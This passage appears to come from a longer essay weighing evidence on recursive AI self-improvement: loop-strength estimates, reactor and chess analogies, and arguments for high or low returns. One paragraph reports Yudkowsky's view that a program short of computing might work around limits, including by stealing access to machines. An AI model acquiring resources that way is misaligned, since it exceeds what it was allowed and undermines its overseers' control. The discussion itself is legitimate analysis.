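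Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. The calculation is loose in several places. It combines a survey about one model with the score of another, and they think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Anthropic itself put the speed-up of its research at less than a factor of 2 in August. The result also depends heavily on r, as the table shows:

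| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Loop strength if r = 1 | Loop strength if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination passes the threshold. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and early models helped researchers much less than later ones. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, enough to pass the threshold with r = 1. Nobody has published data that would reveal such a change.

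In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the researchers, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration in an earlier version of the work "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a fair reading of their numbers, which are more useful for identifying what laboratories should measure than for predicting what will happen.

The measured pace of progress can't replace these estimates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, to compare the strength of feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. It points out that a laboratory could pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid in a laboratory that hasn't passed it.

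Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of training than with others, which could produce "growth spurts". If a kernel already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. By Amdahl's law, any necessary algorithm that AI can't improve will eventually limit the overall speedup. AI might also get much better at optimising algorithms, where tests quickly show whether a change worked, but improve less at jobs where success is hard to check.

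### The case for high returns

Yudkowsky argued that such limits matter less than they appear to. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) set out three possible answers to how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrated them with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to about 1.0006 further neutrons on average, so the reaction grew slowly.

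With k below 1, self-improvement dies out. One argument for expecting this case is that many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain. Suppose a program invests a million units of work and its return is the base-10 logarithm of that, or 6 units. If it reinvests those 6, its return rises only to 6.0000026.

If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the economy, but no single program matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had objected to the idea of an isolated seed AI because growth is social.

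Yudkowsky himself favoured the third answer, that k is well above 1 and that rounds are short. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. So large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more selection.
2. Since then, people have built agriculture, science and computers on top of one another, without being able to make their brains larger or faster.
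3. An AI could use its gains to obtain a larger, faster or better-designed mind, which people could not do.
4. Its growth should therefore be much steeper than human growth.

Human evolution is evidence against very steep diminishing returns, at least over the range between *Australopithecus* and people. But brains also grew a great deal over that period, so part of the gain came from more hardware, which a program doesn't get by rewriting its code. People may also have a biased view of how hard the process was, because a species whose evolution had stalled at an earlier stage could not discuss it. Yudkowsky called his short version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified", though he thought a fuller analysis led to about the same conclusion.

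The third step is a better reason to expect faster growth than to expect an explosion, because it doesn't establish how much an AI would gain from improving its own mind.

Yudkowsky also noted that a capable program, unlike a reactor, might work around a limit on its growth. The uranium in a reactor can't remove a rod that absorbs neutrons, but a program that runs short of computing might write more efficient code, buy more machines or steal access to them. A bottleneck that would stop a simple process may therefore only delay a program that can plan.

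The reactor also illustrates Ord's point about the length of a round. It doubled its output every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could shut the reaction down after 28 minutes because its rounds were slow enough and he understood the physics well enough to know what to expect.

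Chalmers's argument of 2010 leads to a similar conclusion with fewer claims about speed. It has three premises:

1. There will be AI at the human level.
2. If there is, there will later be AI that is more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI of that kind, there will later be superintelligence.

Each premise assumes that no disaster, decision to stop or other obstacle intervenes. The third premise requires many rounds of improvement, so it depends most on the proportionality thesis, the claim that the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion to intelligence.

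Chalmers's premises could all be true without anything resembling an intelligence explosion, because the proportionality thesis covers how good the next system is but not how long it takes to build. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last but takes 30% longer to design. The thesis holds, and intelligence has no upper limit, but the tenth generation takes over ten times as long as the first. If the first took a year, all ten would take 43 years and multiply intelligence by about 2.6.

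### Chess and the case for low returns

The computer scientist Ed Felten used computer chess to make a case for low returns in a series of blog posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% of the points in their games. Over more than 30 years, the speed of computers and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially, but the best programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line.

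Felten suggested that designing machines might be like this, with an exponential increase in the designer's intelligence bringing only a linear improvement in its designs. If a machine's rate of improvement depended on the logarithm of its intelligence, it would improve only slightly faster than linearly. He thought this was very plausible, though he accepted that nobody could know.

Readers objected that the straight line depends on the scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one, but thought Elo was the natural choice because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate and used it to divide players into evenly spaced classes. Ord disagrees because an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. On that measure, chess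 programs have improved exponentially.

Measuring programs by their odds against a fixed opponent instead of their ratings improves the returns less than it seems to. Felten puts the growth in ratings at about 50 points a year, which raises a program's odds by about a third. Computing power grew by about 60% a year. If algorithms improved at the same rate, the combined input grew about 2.6-fold a year, so doubling the input raised the odds by only about 24%, which is still a strongly diminishing return. If a process fed such gains back into itself, its percentage growth would slow, although it would do much better than the logarithm in Felten's example.

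A better reply is that chess programs don't design chess programs, and playing chess may be a poor model for AI research. Estimates of r are still rough, but they come from AI software itself, so they are more direct evidence than the chess figures. Most are close to 1, well above what the chess figures would suggest.

Felten's concern nevertheless applies to part of the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch index, however efficient its software already is. As in chess, exponential inputs produce a linear output. Whether this amounts to diminishing returns depends on what a point is worth. If each point raises research productivity by the same percentage, useful work grows exponentially as the score rises linearly. Felten is right about diminishing returns if each point adds only a fixed amount of work.

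He also pointed out that chess skill has an upper limit, because nobody can play better than perfectly. He cited research that put a perfect player's rating at about 3,600. The best program on his graph was at about 3,400, and DeepMind's AlphaZero was perhaps at 3,500. He therefore expected progress to level off within a few years.

### Stopping far above human level

Brown claims that a self-improving program could run into diminishing returns and still end up far above people. This is true of at least one ability, chess. The highest rating any person has achieved is 2,882. If ratings for people and computers are comparable, a program rated 3,500 would be expected to lose fewer than 3 points in every 100 against that player. Returns in chess diminished and a hard limit was close, but the limit was well above the human level.

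Whether it is true of intelligence in general depends on how the returns diminish. Suppose a program's first round of self-improvement doubles its efficiency, and each later round achieves a fixed fraction of the previous round's gain, counted in doublings:

| Each round's gain, as a share of the last | Total doublings | Final efficiency, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 times |
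| 90% | 10 | About 1,000 times |
| 95% | 20 | About 1,000,000 times |

Self-improvement with diminishing returns can therefore stop at almost any level. Brown was right that diminishing returns don't imply stopping near human level, but he gave no reason to expect the shares in the lower rows. Chalmers's example of a failed explosion also has diminishing returns, and it ends only about 21% above its starting point.

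Self-improvement may have no end point, because progress slows but never stops if r stays constant at some value below 1. Its pace then matters more than where it leads. If the first doubling takes 100 days, a million-fold improvement takes about 300 years when r is 0.7 and about 12 and a half years when r is 0.9. Returns diminish in both cases, but only the first would give people generations to adapt.

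Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider what a million-fold improvement in software would mean. They start with 30,000 AIs, each as able as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. They cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the improvement might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each considerably more capable and thinking four times as fast as before. This would make 30 million AI researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. The gap in ability between each AI and the top human expert would be about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one.

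Most of this comes from the number of copies and their speed, which are easier to extrapolate than ability. A thousand times as many copies at four times the speed accounts for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 for making each copy more capable. It is hard to say how much 250 times the computing would improve judgement or originality. Even if it improved neither, the weaker version of Brown's claim would be supported, because that many copies would far outproduce human researchers at any work that doesn't have to wait for experiments.

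The weak point is the claim that there is room for a million-fold gain. Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the limits partly on interviews in which people guessed how large various gains might be. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the two described the estimates as "especially speculative" and accepted that the range of possible values should be much wider.

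Ord lists several ceilings that a program might reach long before the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible mind, and the available data may lack much of what a program needs to learn some skills. Self-improvement may also stall because of a limitation in the AI that started it. EURISKO had a poor grasp of programming and was far below human level when it stopped, probably because of such a limitation.
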